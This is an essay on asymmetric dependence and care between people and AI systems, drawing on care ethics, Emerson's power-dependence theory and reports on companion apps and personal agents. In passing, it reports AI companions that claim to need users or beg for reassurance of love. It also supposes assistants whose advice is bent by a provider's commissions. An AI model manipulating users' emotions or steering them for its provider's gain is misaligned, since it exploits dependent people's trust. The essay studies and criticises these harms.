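# Asymmetric dependence and care in human–AI relationships

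## Unequal care relationships and the place of AI in them

In a relationship of asymmetric dependence, one party needs the other much more than the other needs it. An infant depends on its parents to stay alive, while the parents could live without the infant. A patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon, and a frail old man depends on whoever brings his meals and counts out his pills. Such relationships are ordinary, since everyone begins life in one and many people who live long enough end life in one. They are also risky, because the more dependent person often cannot easily check what the other is doing or turn to someone else.

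Until recently, the stronger party in an unequal care relationship was a person or an institution staffed by people. Companies now offer AI systems that manage people's errands and money or keep them company. Some of these come close to a caregiver design, in which an AI system looks after a user's welfare over time as well as carrying out requests. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, has proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, with very capable AI relating to people as a mother does to her child. In both cases, the system may grow more capable, the company behind it may change its aims, and the needs of the people who rely on it will change. It is uncertain whether the relationship can stay safe for them through these changes.

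People can depend on AI in very different ways, as two invented examples show. Ruth is 78, widowed and frail. An assistant on her tablet reminds her which pills to take, reorders them, pays her bills and talks with her after supper. Daniel is 24 and healthy, and has moved for work to a city where he knows nobody. He talks to a character in a companion app for hours a day, mostly at night. Ruth would need someone's help even if AI did not exist, whereas Daniel needs company, as most people do, and is healthy enough to look for it elsewhere.

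*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a real case similar to Daniel's. A 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, whose friends and family live in another country and whose husband works long hours, began by asking a general chatbot to count the calories in her dogs' food. About two years later, she and the chatbot were saying they loved each other. She told Tait, "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion."

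### How two parties can be unequal

Unequal need defines asymmetric dependence, but other inequalities usually accompany it. In the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of professionals and their clients, as *Professional Responsibilities* summarises it, the client depends on the professional in ways the professional does not depend on the client. The two have unequal power to affect each other's interests, and one of them has special knowledge or skill that can help or harm the other. Trust shapes such a relationship more than contract does, since a patient has to rely on the doctor whether or not the doctor has promised anything.

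Ability is what each party can do. Ruth cannot reliably sort a week's tablets, and the assistant can keep track of them. Daniel could do nearly everything the app does for him, except keep himself company at two in the morning. One party can be more able than the other without being needed. For example, a chess program plays far better than its owner, who can delete it without missing it.

Knowledge is unequal when one party understands more about the world or about the other party, as a doctor knows more medicine than the patient and a fair amount about the patient. With software, memory of the relationship itself is also unequal. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, define this as a structural imbalance in which one party is far better able to record, keep, retrieve and combine the parties' shared history, and can use it selectively. They imagine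 an AI financial adviser that reminds a user of last year's regrets about impulse buying in January. The reminder may help, but it also makes the adviser the authority on what passed between them. In their other example, a user disputes a refused loan, and the provider cites archived conversations that the user has no comparable record of.

In a friendship, both people forget things, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Dorri and Zwick predict that unequal memory matters most in long, intimate, high-stakes relationships, and where one system covers many parts of a person's life. The situation in Ruth's kitchen is close to this. Their paper is theoretical, though, and the predictions still need testing.

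Leaving can also be harder for one party than for the other. A dependent may lack exit, meaning the ability to leave without more hardship than they can bear, for emotional or practical reasons. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) uses "emotional dependence" for attachments that a user finds hard or impossible to break, and "material dependence" for cases where leaving would also cause practical difficulties. In one of its examples, a visually impaired person decides not to register for an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If they lose the assistant, they lose that guidance, and they never joined the programme that could have replaced it. Ruth's dependence is mostly material and Daniel's mostly emotional, although Ruth would miss the evening talk.

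The remaining inequality is in who can change the terms of the relationship. A landlord can raise the rent, and a parent can move bedtime. Friends have little of this power, because each can change only their own conduct. For people who rely on an AI system, this may be the most important inequality, and the power lies mainly with a company that takes no visible part in the conversation.

### User, system and provider

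In most familiar care relationships, the inequalities all favor the same party. A parent, for example, is stronger than the child, knows more and sets the rules. In human–AI relationships, different inequalities favor different parties among the user, the system and the provider (the company or institution that builds and runs the system and can change or withdraw it).

Ruth can tell the assistant to be quiet, and Daniel chose his companion's name and manner, so they seem to be in charge. But the system may know and do more than they can, and it has nothing at stake. Manzini and colleagues point out that an assistant has no real will or emotions for the user to influence, so the ordinary sanctions of disappointment, anger or lost trust do not affect it. They assume the system has no experiences, but leave open whether an AI could have them.

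Some AI products make a one-way dependence look mutual to the user. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had AI companions that claimed to need them, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

The provider controls one side of the conversation from outside. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, calls this constitutive control: the power to determine how the system responds, to change those responses without the system's consent or resistance, and to end the system's continuing identity. Lange argues that human relationships sometimes contain one of these powers, but that no single outsider ever holds all three. Parents who employ a nanny can set her hours and ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but they cannot rewrite her temperament and would have to hire someone else if they disliked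 it.

A provider can change an AI companion's temperament while keeping its name, face and message history. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed sexual roleplay in an update, and users who had had their companions for months or years found them "cold" and "distant". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days. Lange notes that in both cases users could not prevent or reverse the change from within the conversation. Nor could they complain there to the company responsible. Lange compares them to Roxane in Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who falls in love with words that Cyrano supplies and Christian speaks. Even if she knew this, a complaint to Christian would not reach Cyrano.

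The provider's power varies. Tait also interviewed a software engineer whose AI girlfriend runs on a platform he wrote himself, which uses several language models at once. He holds some of the power a provider would normally have, though he presumably doesn't train the models. Few users, and certainly not Ruth, could do the same.

Providers also depend on users, but only as a group. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that the company's existing apps earn a few hundred dollars a year per user, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. He expects the company's new personal agent, Muse, to earn more than that, as Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. When one user leaves, a company like this loses perhaps a few hundred dollars a year, but when the company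 withdraws a service, someone in Ruth's position may lose the arrangement that keeps her out of hospital. The provider has a reason to act if many users complain, but very little reason to act if only one person is in trouble.

The source of the money matters as well as the amount. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. An agent funded this way could help a person keep to a budget while its provider earns more whenever that person spends.

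### Tools, employees, friends and therapists

A pill box with an alarm is a tool. Ruth may rely on it heavily, and if it breaks she has reason to be annoyed, but nobody has wronged her. Lange says much the same of office software, and contrasts it with AI companions, whose design leads users to expect commitment. The alarm also rings the same way whether Ruth is well or ill. A caregiver design would register that she had skipped two doses and seemed confused, and would act without being asked. It differs from a very good tool because it keeps track of how a person is faring over weeks and months and acts on it.

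A paid carer, who is an employee, does that too. But she needs her wages, which gives the person she looks after some hold over her. She can refuse an order or resign. She also has her own character, which neither her client nor an agency can quickly change.

Friends need each other at different times. If Daniel ignored a friend for a month, the friend might be hurt and might stop calling, and Daniel would have a friendship to repair. His AI companion can produce messages that sound hurt, but his silence doesn't hurt it, and he never has to support it through a crisis of its own.

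Therapy is the closest comparison because it is also one-sided by design. Sessions focus on the client's troubles, not the therapist's. But therapists work within limits. Their professional norms combine friendliness with steps to keep an emotional distance, and Manzini and colleagues suggest those norms as a possible template for AI assistants. Sessions also end, and therapists commonly aim to help clients reach a point where they no longer need therapy. Ruth's assistant has no scheduled sessions, and it helps with both her gas bill and her grief, sometimes in the same conversation.

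General-purpose systems shift between these roles, so it is hard to settle which rules should apply. Manzini and colleagues describe a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn programming and begins to confide in it, assuming it can handle that too. People's expectations are also unsettled. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 US adults how each party should behave in seven kinds of relationship, including close friends and mental health provider and patient. Some respondents read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. The second group tended to resist norms of care and romance, although no relationship differed from its human version in every respect. Because the AI was imaginary, the survey measured what people consider appropriate, which may be a poor guide to how they use real chatbots.

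### Products and uses today

Few products meet the definition of a caregiver design in full. Several approach it from different sides.

Companion apps do so through the relationship. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines them by a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas a general assistant's session ends once it has answered a question. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 35 percent had tried one and 8 percent called themselves frequent users. User counts for individual apps are less reliable. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, puts Character.AI at around 20 million monthly users and repeats the app CHAI's self-reported figure of 10 million.

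People probably use general assistants for emotional purposes more than they use companion apps, though general assistants were not designed as companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counted 27 percent of US adult internet users as emotional users of AI. Its definition is broad enough to include someone who had used a chatbot only for amusement in the past six months. A better measure of dependence is the 24 percent of the group, or roughly one in fifteen adult internet users, who would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. In the same group, 36 percent agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Daniel is the more typical user, since the group includes 36 percent of internet users aged 18 to 29, compared with 14 percent of those aged 65 and over.

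Other surveys have produced very different totals, mostly because their questions differed. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) cites research in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 reported some experience of using chatbots for companionship. But under 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 reported an emotional bond, and no age group had a higher rate.

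Elder-care systems typically combine reminders and conversation with a way to alert relatives. Counts of their users are harder to find, but the need is large, with about one in four US adults looking after a loved one, according to *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026). Spruill describes Heather Ruby, who turned to ChatGPT while caring for her husband through cancer, named it Lloyd and came to rely on it as a friend. Three months after the diagnosis, she began building an app to support both carers and the people they care for. In such a case, the carer may be a dependent as well as the patient.

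Personal agents approach caregiving by doing things for people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and users can connect it to their email, calendars and bank accounts. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half. Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, some weeks after launch, more than 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week. Zuckerberg later said that about a quarter of the people who had set one up used it daily. Ruth's assistant is in effect a personal agent with a companion's manner, and both agent and companion products are moving towards that combination.

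### What "stable" and "safe" mean

A relationship of this kind is stable if it keeps serving the dependent when abilities, incentives or needs change. Ruth's memory may begin to fail, and the reminders that suited her at 78 may no longer work at 81. Her provider may start to take a commission on what she buys. A new model may be able to move her savings as well as pay her bills. A stable relationship stays good for her through each of these changes. A relationship can also last without being stable in this sense. Daniel's app could run unchanged for ten years, but it would not be serving him if he stopped looking for anyone else to talk to in that time.

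A relationship is safe if it does the dependent no serious harm, even if it ends. Suppose Ruth's provider closes the service, but gives her a year's notice, hands her prescriptions and payment records to a home-care agency, and keeps the reminders running until a nurse has taken over. The relationship was safe, although it wasn't stable. Now suppose the service adapts well for years to everything that happens to her, but nobody else still knows which pills she takes. That relationship is stable but unsafe, because a week's outage could kill her.

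## What makes something care

Care means attending and responding to another's needs for that person's sake, in a way the person can take up. This definition draws on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people who depend on one another, whereas most older theories started from independent adults. A service can be stable and safe without anyone caring about the people who use it. A water company may supply a town through droughts and changes of owner without any of its staff needing to know how a particular customer is getting on.

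### Justice and care

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces the theory mainly to two writers of the 1980s, the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Gilligan was responding to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who had described moral growth as a series of stages in which people first respond to punishment and reward, then conform to social norms, and may finally reason from impartial principles. Kohlberg had based the stages on findings from boys and men. Girls and women seemed to stop at the middle stage.

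Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) drew on studies of women deciding whether to end a pregnancy. Their reasoning also developed, but around the questions of who would be hurt or helped and which relationships a choice would keep or break. In the last stages, they counted themselves as no less important than the others involved. Psychotherapy Networker's *The Untold Story*, an interview with Gilligan, links the ethic of justice to ideals of independence and self-sufficiency, and the ethic of care to the realities of relationship. Critics questioned her methods and results, and she later reported that about half of women answered in the voice of care, while men rarely did. The contrast between the two ways of reasoning doesn't depend on those figures.

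Suppose Ruth's assistant fails for a week. We would need to ask what happened about her pills, which is a question of care, as well as questions of justice, such as whether the provider broke its contract and whether it treated her like its other customers. The political theorist Joan Tronto accepts in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) that there are always more needs than carers can meet, so carers also need a theory of justice to help decide which are most urgent.

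### Noddings on the two sides of care

Noddings disagrees with the common description of empathy as putting oneself in another's place, because she thinks this projects the carer's own outlook onto the other person. "I do not project; I receive the other into myself," she writes in a chapter that Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*. Her example is a lunch with a colleague she has little respect for. He begins to talk about his time in the wartime navy and how his treatment there led him to become a teacher. She would have behaved differently in his position, but for a moment she feels what he felt. Her professional opinion of him stays the same, though she can never again be entirely without regard for him.

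Noddings first called this receptive attention "engrossment", then dropped the word because some readers took it to mean infatuation. Attention leads to motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy begins to flow towards the other person's needs. The carer need not approve of everything the person wants, but she has to start from how things actually are for that person. *Why Care About Caring?*, the opening chapter of Noddings's book *Caring* (1984), describes a teacher who loves mathematics and meets a boy who hates it. The teacher decides to make him love it too, without asking what hating it is like.

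Planning carries a similar risk. To help someone, a carer has to treat part of that person's life as a problem to solve, and Noddings accepts this as long as the carer keeps returning to the person. Otherwise, she says, "I now care about a problem instead of a person." An assistant that tracks the percentage of doses Ruth takes could easily make this mistake, since it can raise that percentage.

A caring relation also depends on the person who receives care. In Noddings's formal definition, W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X, and X recognises that W cares for X. A man who pays for his mother's nursing home but never visits, writes or telephones fails the first condition. According to Noddings's *Caring in education* (2005), the second condition fails in many schools, where teachers work hard for their students but the students still complain that nobody cares. Recognition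 need not mean thanks; a baby's smile or a student's growing confidence in her own project is enough.

AI products can satisfy the second condition without the first. If the people in the Elon University survey who believed that AI cares about them are mistaken, they feel cared for but aren't, which is the opposite of the students' situation. Neither is a caring relation by Noddings's definition.

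### Tronto's four phases

Recognition is too much to ask of a patient in a coma. Tronto, who developed her account with Berenice Fisher, puts more weight on whether the carer has met the need. Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, divides care into four phases, each of which exercises a particular virtue:

- *Caring about* is noticing a need, such as working out why a baby is crying. It takes attentiveness.
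- *Caring for* is accepting that one has to do something about it. It takes responsibility, which people show they lack when they walk past a homeless man and think that somebody should help.
- *Caregiving* is the work itself, and takes competence.
- *Care-receiving* is the response to that work. It takes responsiveness, because the carer has to look again, see whether the need has gone and notice any new ones.

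Tronto is unusual in treating competence as a moral matter. She imagines a poorly funded school that orders a teacher to teach mathematics, although he knows none. It seems harsh to blame him if he does his best, but if effort were enough, the officials who assigned him could say they had "taken care of" mathematics while the children learned none. A town council could make the same mistake by giving every isolated pensioner a tablet and reporting that it had dealt with loneliness.

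Responsiveness guards against a different failure, in which carers assume they can define vulnerable people's needs for them. Tronto asks carers to consider the other person's position as that person expresses it. *Technology Caregiving* (2026), which looks at how older adults get help with everyday digital tasks, takes up the same idea and treats the recipient's response as the only reliable sign that help met the need. But a response can mislead. Ruth may say she is fine because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, so a good carer would also check her pill box.

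### Kittay on labour, attitude and virtue

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay writes partly as the mother of Sesha, who cannot speak or read, needs help with everything she does, and loves music, food and company. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay separates three meanings of "care". As labour, it is the skilled work of maintaining people when they are in need. As an attitude, it is a positive emotional bond and an investment in the other's well-being. As a virtue, it is a disposition to shift one's interest from one's own situation to that of the person in need. Affection makes this shift easier, but people can also make it for strangers.

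A carer can do the labour without having the attitude. Kittay holds that the result will not be good care, because a carer who isn't openly responsive to the other person can't understand what that person requires. Kittay therefore requires the attitude for the knowledge it makes possible as well as for its warmth. If a system could find out what Ruth needs in some other way, the part of Kittay's reason that concerns knowledge would not apply to it.

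Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) describes a carer as having a "transparent self", meaning that she looks past her own needs and interests to see the other person's clearly. She doesn't give herself up, because then there would no longer be two people in the relationship, each with a claim on the other.

The person must also be able to take up what the carer offers. Sesha can use a wheelchair van and the help of a good attendant, but not the chances that anti-discrimination law gives her. Kittay writes, "Unless the provisions are appropriate, they are not care." By this standard, a leaflet about side effects would not be care if the print were too small for Ruth to read, however kindly somebody meant it.

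### Who looks after the carer

Care takes time and strength that the carer would otherwise spend on her own needs. Kittay argues that others should therefore support the carer. She calls this doulia, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Sesha can't support her own carers, so the support has to come from third parties, including society at large. They owe it because each of them is also "some mother's child" and survived infancy only because somebody looked after them.

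An AI caregiver changes this arrangement. Ruth's assistant doesn't get tired or have a child of its own to neglect, and if it has no needs, nobody owes it relief. That question would reopen if AI systems turned out to have experiences. Somebody still owes it to Ruth to maintain the assistant and pay for it, because a neglected system will fail her just as an exhausted carer would. Human carers also keep their claim to help. If Ruth has a daughter who drives over on Sundays, the daughter still needs support even when the assistant handles the pills.

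Doulia also brings other people into the house, because a carer who needs rest needs someone to cover. A neighbour who covers for an afternoon may notice a bruise or see that the carer has become short-tempered. An AI assistant that never needs rest could remove this safeguard, since nobody would need to come and cover for it.

A machine without needs has nothing of its own to look past, but that does not make it the ideal transparent self, because its provider's interests can shape what it notices and suggests. A human carer can catch herself putting her own convenience first, but Ruth's assistant may be unable to detect that a commission has changed its recommendations.

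### What good care aims at

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik contrasts care with a contract, in which independent parties trade what each wants. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, Gopnik (2023) describes care as a relationship in which one person has abilities or resources that the other lacks, and uses them to help the other reach goals that may conflict with the carer's own. Gopnik knows a home nurse who shops for her patients and sets rat traps in their rooms, although no insurer pays for either. Teachers and therapists must also help people form their own wishes, which may be very unlike the teacher's or therapist's.

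In their *Introduction* to a volume on the social science of caregiving, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) distinguish several aims a carer might have. She may pursue what is objectively good for the person or what the person thinks best. These aims conflict when an elderly father insists on meals that are bad for him, which raises the question of paternalism, or how far she may overrule him. She may also try to give him the means to pursue his own goals. Care and power relationships are both unequal, but in a power relationship the weaker party serves the stronger party's interests.

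In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) argues that true care must empower people to care for each other and to stop needing care. He illustrates the opposite with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms and a Machine supplies their food, medicine and conversation. The people lose the ability to support one another. The Machine also has unusually strong infants killed at birth because they would be unhappy in the life it provides. Christian concludes from this that a carer must accept people as they are, rather than require them to suit the care on offer.

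He also thinks caring for someone requires looking beyond what they want at the moment, since a system that learned a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) similarly distinguishes catering from caring, and argues that current AI systems overwhelmingly cater, satisfying the immediate request and leaving people fewer occasions to work out what matters to them.

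This standard is fairly clear for Daniel. A companion that cared for him would help him find friends in the city, and he would come to need it less. Ruth, however, is unlikely to need less help at 81 than at 78. Christian grants that care late in life cannot aim at self-sufficiency as parenting does, but thinks it can keep some of the same spirit. Ruth can still decide what she eats and check on a widowed neighbour. An assistant can help her care for the neighbour by reminding her of the neighbour's birthday, but if it sends the greeting for her, it takes over a small thing she could have done.

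### The argument that AI cannot care

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", a line Rousse quotes with approval. The philosopher Paul Thagard has made a more biological objection, which Boran (2026) reports in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. Maternal feeling in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Together, these points suggest an argument:

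1. To care about someone, it must matter to you how that person fares.
2. Things can matter only to a being that has feelings, or at least has something of its own at stake.
3. AI systems have no feelings, because they lack the biology that produces them, and they have nothing at stake.
4. Therefore it cannot matter to an AI system how anyone fares, and it cannot care.

The first premise is hard to give up. Some care theorists loosen the link between care and emotion, but they keep the idea that the other person matters. Noddings says that feeling is essential to caring, but allows that a carer may not be aware of any emotion. Rousse describes care as a set of skills people can cultivate, rather than as affection. Gopnik argues that we come to love people because we look after them. A night nurse may be too tired to feel anything when a patient rings for the fourth time. She still cares if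 she gets up because the patient is in pain and wouldn't be satisfied with just silencing the bell.

Thagard's point gives the third premise limited support, because it explains how humans come to care but doesn't show that nothing could come to care by other means. Still, the premise is plausible for Ruth's assistant, since there is no good evidence that it feels anything. Its fluent talk about feelings is weak evidence because it learned to talk from people who have feelings.

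*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes a way to give a machine a stake. Its theory concerns embodied agents that try to preserve themselves and keep their options open in a shared world. Such an agent often does better by coordinating with others, so protecting their options can become a stable way of protecting its own. The proposal is theoretical, and asymmetric dependence is a problem for it. An agent of this kind has reason to look after others while they are useful to it, so this mechanism might leave out someone like Ruth.

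Defenders of machine care can accept the whole argument but deny that it matters much. They can say that Ruth needs something to notice when she is confused and respond well every time, and that she would be better off with a reliable machine than with a loving son who forgets her tablets. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) considers a version of this defence, in which a robot's "synthetic sensitivity" to people's reactions is a good enough substitute for empathy. He objects that this defence might also endorse care from sociopaths. He describes empathy as a felt acknowledgement that both parties are vulnerable, which prompts a carer to pay attention and act. He concedes that too much emotional involvement causes problems in some caring professions, such as psychotherapy, and that an impartial AI might partly remedy them.

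The defence works well for needs that someone can specify and check. People don't need the pharmacist who fills their prescription to care about them. The defence is weaker when someone needs company. When Ruth talks about her husband after supper, part of the comfort may come from believing that the listener cares. If the listener doesn't, she is getting less than she thinks. Some people will still want the conversation knowing this, and it would be odd to tell them it is worthless.

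Reliability also needs an explanation. A daughter's love gives Ruth some reason to expect help even when helping is inconvenient and nobody is checking, though this guarantee is imperfect, since some parents are neglected. A system without feelings would need another basis for reliability, and Boran points out that simulated caring guarantees nothing once incentives change. That basis might be a care disposition, a lasting tendency in the system to give weight to people's welfare when it acts. A system could have one in this sense whether or not it feels anything. The evidence would be how it acts when Ruth's welfare conflicts with another goal.

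### Who the carer is

Tronto's phases of care can fall to different parties, so if anything cares for Ruth, it need not be the assistant alone. The assistant notices a missed dose and does some of the work of caring, but only the provider can accept responsibility, because only the provider can pay compensation or be made to explain its actions in court. The provider can also change the assistant's behavior from outside, as Lange showed.

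Care homes divide the work in a similar way, and a resident can receive real care even if the owner has never met her. Payment doesn't rule out care either, since Gopnik and colleagues observe that someone other than the recipient usually pays a professional carer. But a care home has someone between the owner and the resident who can depart from the owner's instructions for the resident's sake, and Ruth's provider may not. Gopnik's nurse, for example, set the rat traps without asking the insurer. An assistant has that freedom only to the extent that its provider builds it in and doesn't remove it.

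This makes companies' use of the word "care" contentious. In July 2026, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, warned of "care-washing", in which caring words disguise conduct that serves the company rather than the user. They cite the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude, which refers to genuine care and users' well-being, and an OpenAI policy document from June that recommends care work for people who lose their jobs to automation. They worry that such language reassures people while products gather intimate data and encourage overreliance. They argue that caring for someone would sometimes mean discouraging them from using the product. They also fear that people who get used to saying that technology cares will expect less of care, and that governments will treat AI as a substitute for spending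 on human carers. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) similarly objects that technology companies, not the care community, are defining care.

The OpenAI example is the weaker of the two, since recommending care jobs to people is different from describing a product as caring. The best reply for Anthropic is that outsiders can hold the company to a published commitment. Nobody could accuse a company of hypocrisy if it promised only to satisfy requests, but its users would be no safer. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so the wording may affect the model's behavior as well as how the public sees it. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues concede that care language might make caregiving more visible and that AI can help carers, if there are minimum standards and independent oversight.

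The reply succeeds only if outsiders can compare the words with the conduct. This comparison is telling when caring costs the provider money. For example, Daniel's companion might encourage him to spend Friday evening with colleagues, and the provider might see that this behaviour reduces use. The charge of care-washing would be hard to sustain if the provider then kept the behaviour, but fair if the provider quietly removed it.

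### Ruth's missed tablets

Suppose Ruth has skipped her evening water tablet three nights running because it sends her to the bathroom in the dark and she is afraid of falling. She hasn't told anyone. A pharmacist or doctor might let her take it in the morning instead. A good assistant could do most of what this situation calls for. It falls short mainly in responsibility, attitude and lasting disposition, the qualities that would also give Ruth reason to expect the same treatment next year.

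| Criterion | What it requires here | Could the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving her point of view | Asking why she skips the tablet, and starting from her fear | In its behaviour, yes; in Noddings's full sense, only if it can feel |
| Recognition | Ruth senses that her carer minds | Yes, though she may sense it when nothing minds |
| Attentiveness | Noticing the missed doses and the worry behind them | Partly; it cannot see the dark landing unless she mentions it |
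| Responsibility | Someone answers for putting things right | No; the provider or another person must |
| Competence | Consulting a pharmacist or doctor before changing the time | Yes, if the provider has built and tested that step |
| Responsiveness | Checking later that she takes the tablet and feels safer | Yes |
| Labour | Arranging the advice, changing the reminder, fitting a night light | All except the light |
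| Attitude | An emotional investment in how she fares | Not on present evidence |
| Virtue | Putting her needs first next year too, under a new owner if need be | Uncertain, because the provider can change it |
| Transparent self | Keeping other interests out of the advice | Only if the provider keeps its own interests out |
| Uptake | A routine that Ruth can manage | Yes |
| Doulia | Maintenance for the system, and support for her daughter | No; this falls to the provider, family and public |
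| Supporting her agency | Helping Ruth make the call herself | Yes, although calling for her would be quicker |

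## When dependence is harmful

Even excellent care leaves a person depending on whoever gives it. A baby's need for its parents isn't alarming, but most people would worry about a healthy man of 24 who couldn't get through an evening without an app. This is only partly because the baby can't avoid being dependent and the man could.

### Inevitable and created dependence

Kittay regards some dependence as inevitable because it comes with being human, in infancy, illness, disability and frail old age. She thinks it is neither good nor bad in itself. Created dependence comes from arrangements that people could change. For example, a wife who does all the unpaid work of a household may have no income of her own and so depend on her husband's goodwill for money.

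Disability activists argue that society creates much of the dependence that people assume is inevitable. The sociologist Michael Oliver wrote that economic, political and social forces, rather than bodily limits, make disabled people dependent. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People, which Kittay quotes, objected to the assumption that disabled people need to be "looked after". The council argued that this assumption had made many of them passive recipients of professional help, which benefited the professionals' careers. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined independence as making one's own decisions, whether or not one needs help to carry them out.

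Kittay agrees that help can be oppressive, because a carer, unlike the farmers who grow a person's food, is present in that person's life and controls small details of it. But she thinks Heumann's definition leaves out people such as her daughter Sesha, who cannot make many decisions of this kind. The definition could also lead people to treat the attendant who does the washing and dressing as a means to someone else's independence.

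The council's complaint also applies to caregiver designs. An assistant that does everything for Ruth may make her passive, and her passivity will then look like a reason to do more. Its provider, like the professionals, benefits from her dependence.

Ruth's dependence and Daniel's are each partly inevitable and partly created, though hers seems inevitable and his created. Suppose Ruth's bank has closed its local branch and her pharmacy no longer takes orders by telephone. Age has made her frail, but these decisions have made her need an app for things she used to do in person or by phone. Daniel's need for company is as human as his need for food, and only its attachment to one product is created.

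Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, use a distinction from the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds that fits such mixed cases better. The distinction is between vulnerability inherent in being human, vulnerability that circumstances produce, and "pathogenic" vulnerability, which a response meant to help creates or makes worse. Daniel opened the app because he was lonely. If talking to it every night keeps him from meeting anyone, it is making his loneliness worse.

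The origin of a dependence doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. City dwellers depend on supermarkets because of how people have organised towns and farming, and few suffer for it. An infant's dependence is inevitable, but a cruel parent can still exploit it.

### Power and alternatives

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson explained how one party's dependence gives the other party power. He thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without adding "over whom", because power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person. His theory has two definitions and an equation:

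- B's dependence on A rises with how much B has invested in goals that A helps B to reach. It falls as B becomes able to reach those goals elsewhere, after allowing for what it would cost to do so.
- A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome.
- A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or Pab = Dba. The same holds in the other direction, so Pba = Dab.

Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmate and take turns choosing the game. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicts that A will slowly become dominant and that B will agree to A's proposals more often, even if neither child understands why.

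Daniel's case works the same way. When he first moves, two old friends still ring him most evenings, and the app is one of several places where he can find company. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to research, but dividing investment by availability illustrates the idea. If Daniel's investment in the company the app provides is 6 and the availability of company elsewhere is 3, his dependence is 2. Over the next year he is often using the app when his friends ring, and they stop ringing. His investment rises to 8 and availability falls to 1, so his dependence rises to 8.

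The provider's power over Daniel has quadrupled, although the provider may have changed nothing. It still hardly needs him, so he has gained no power in return. He may not notice this. In Emerson's account, power becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker party would rather refuse. Daniel would have cancelled if the subscription had doubled in price in the first month, but after a year he pays the higher price.

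Dorri and Zwick apply Emerson's theory to memory, treating access to the history that the user and the system share as the resource. If the user can't take that history to a rival service, leaving means losing it, so dependence rises however many rivals there are. They expect dependence to rise further when the user comes to believe that they couldn't manage alone.

Emerson lists four changes that would bring an unequal relationship back towards balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one, usually because the weaker one gives it status. Or the weaker parties can combine, as workers do in a union. Daniel can't gain much power by offering status, since a company has little use for one customer's admiration. He could join other users in a complaint. He could also stop wanting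 company at all, which would free him from the provider's power but leave him worse off. Nobody who cared about Daniel would call that a restored balance, but it is one under Emerson's theory, because the theory measures power.

People also adapt in ways that leave the imbalance intact. In what Emerson calls cost reduction, the weaker party changes their values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. Daniel might decide that his old friends were never much good, or that the new price is normal for a close relationship. He would feel better and report being satisfied in a customer survey, but he would be just as dependent.

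### Dependence that can be exploited

Power of this sort is common between people who love each other. Emerson notes that two parties who depend heavily on each other each have great power over the other, even when that power is balanced. Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) gives four conditions that must all hold for one party to exploit another's dependence: the parties have unequal power; the weaker one needs a resource; only one particular party can supply it; and that party has discretionary control, meaning that it can supply or withhold the resource as it chooses. Removing any one condition is therefore enough to prevent exploitation.

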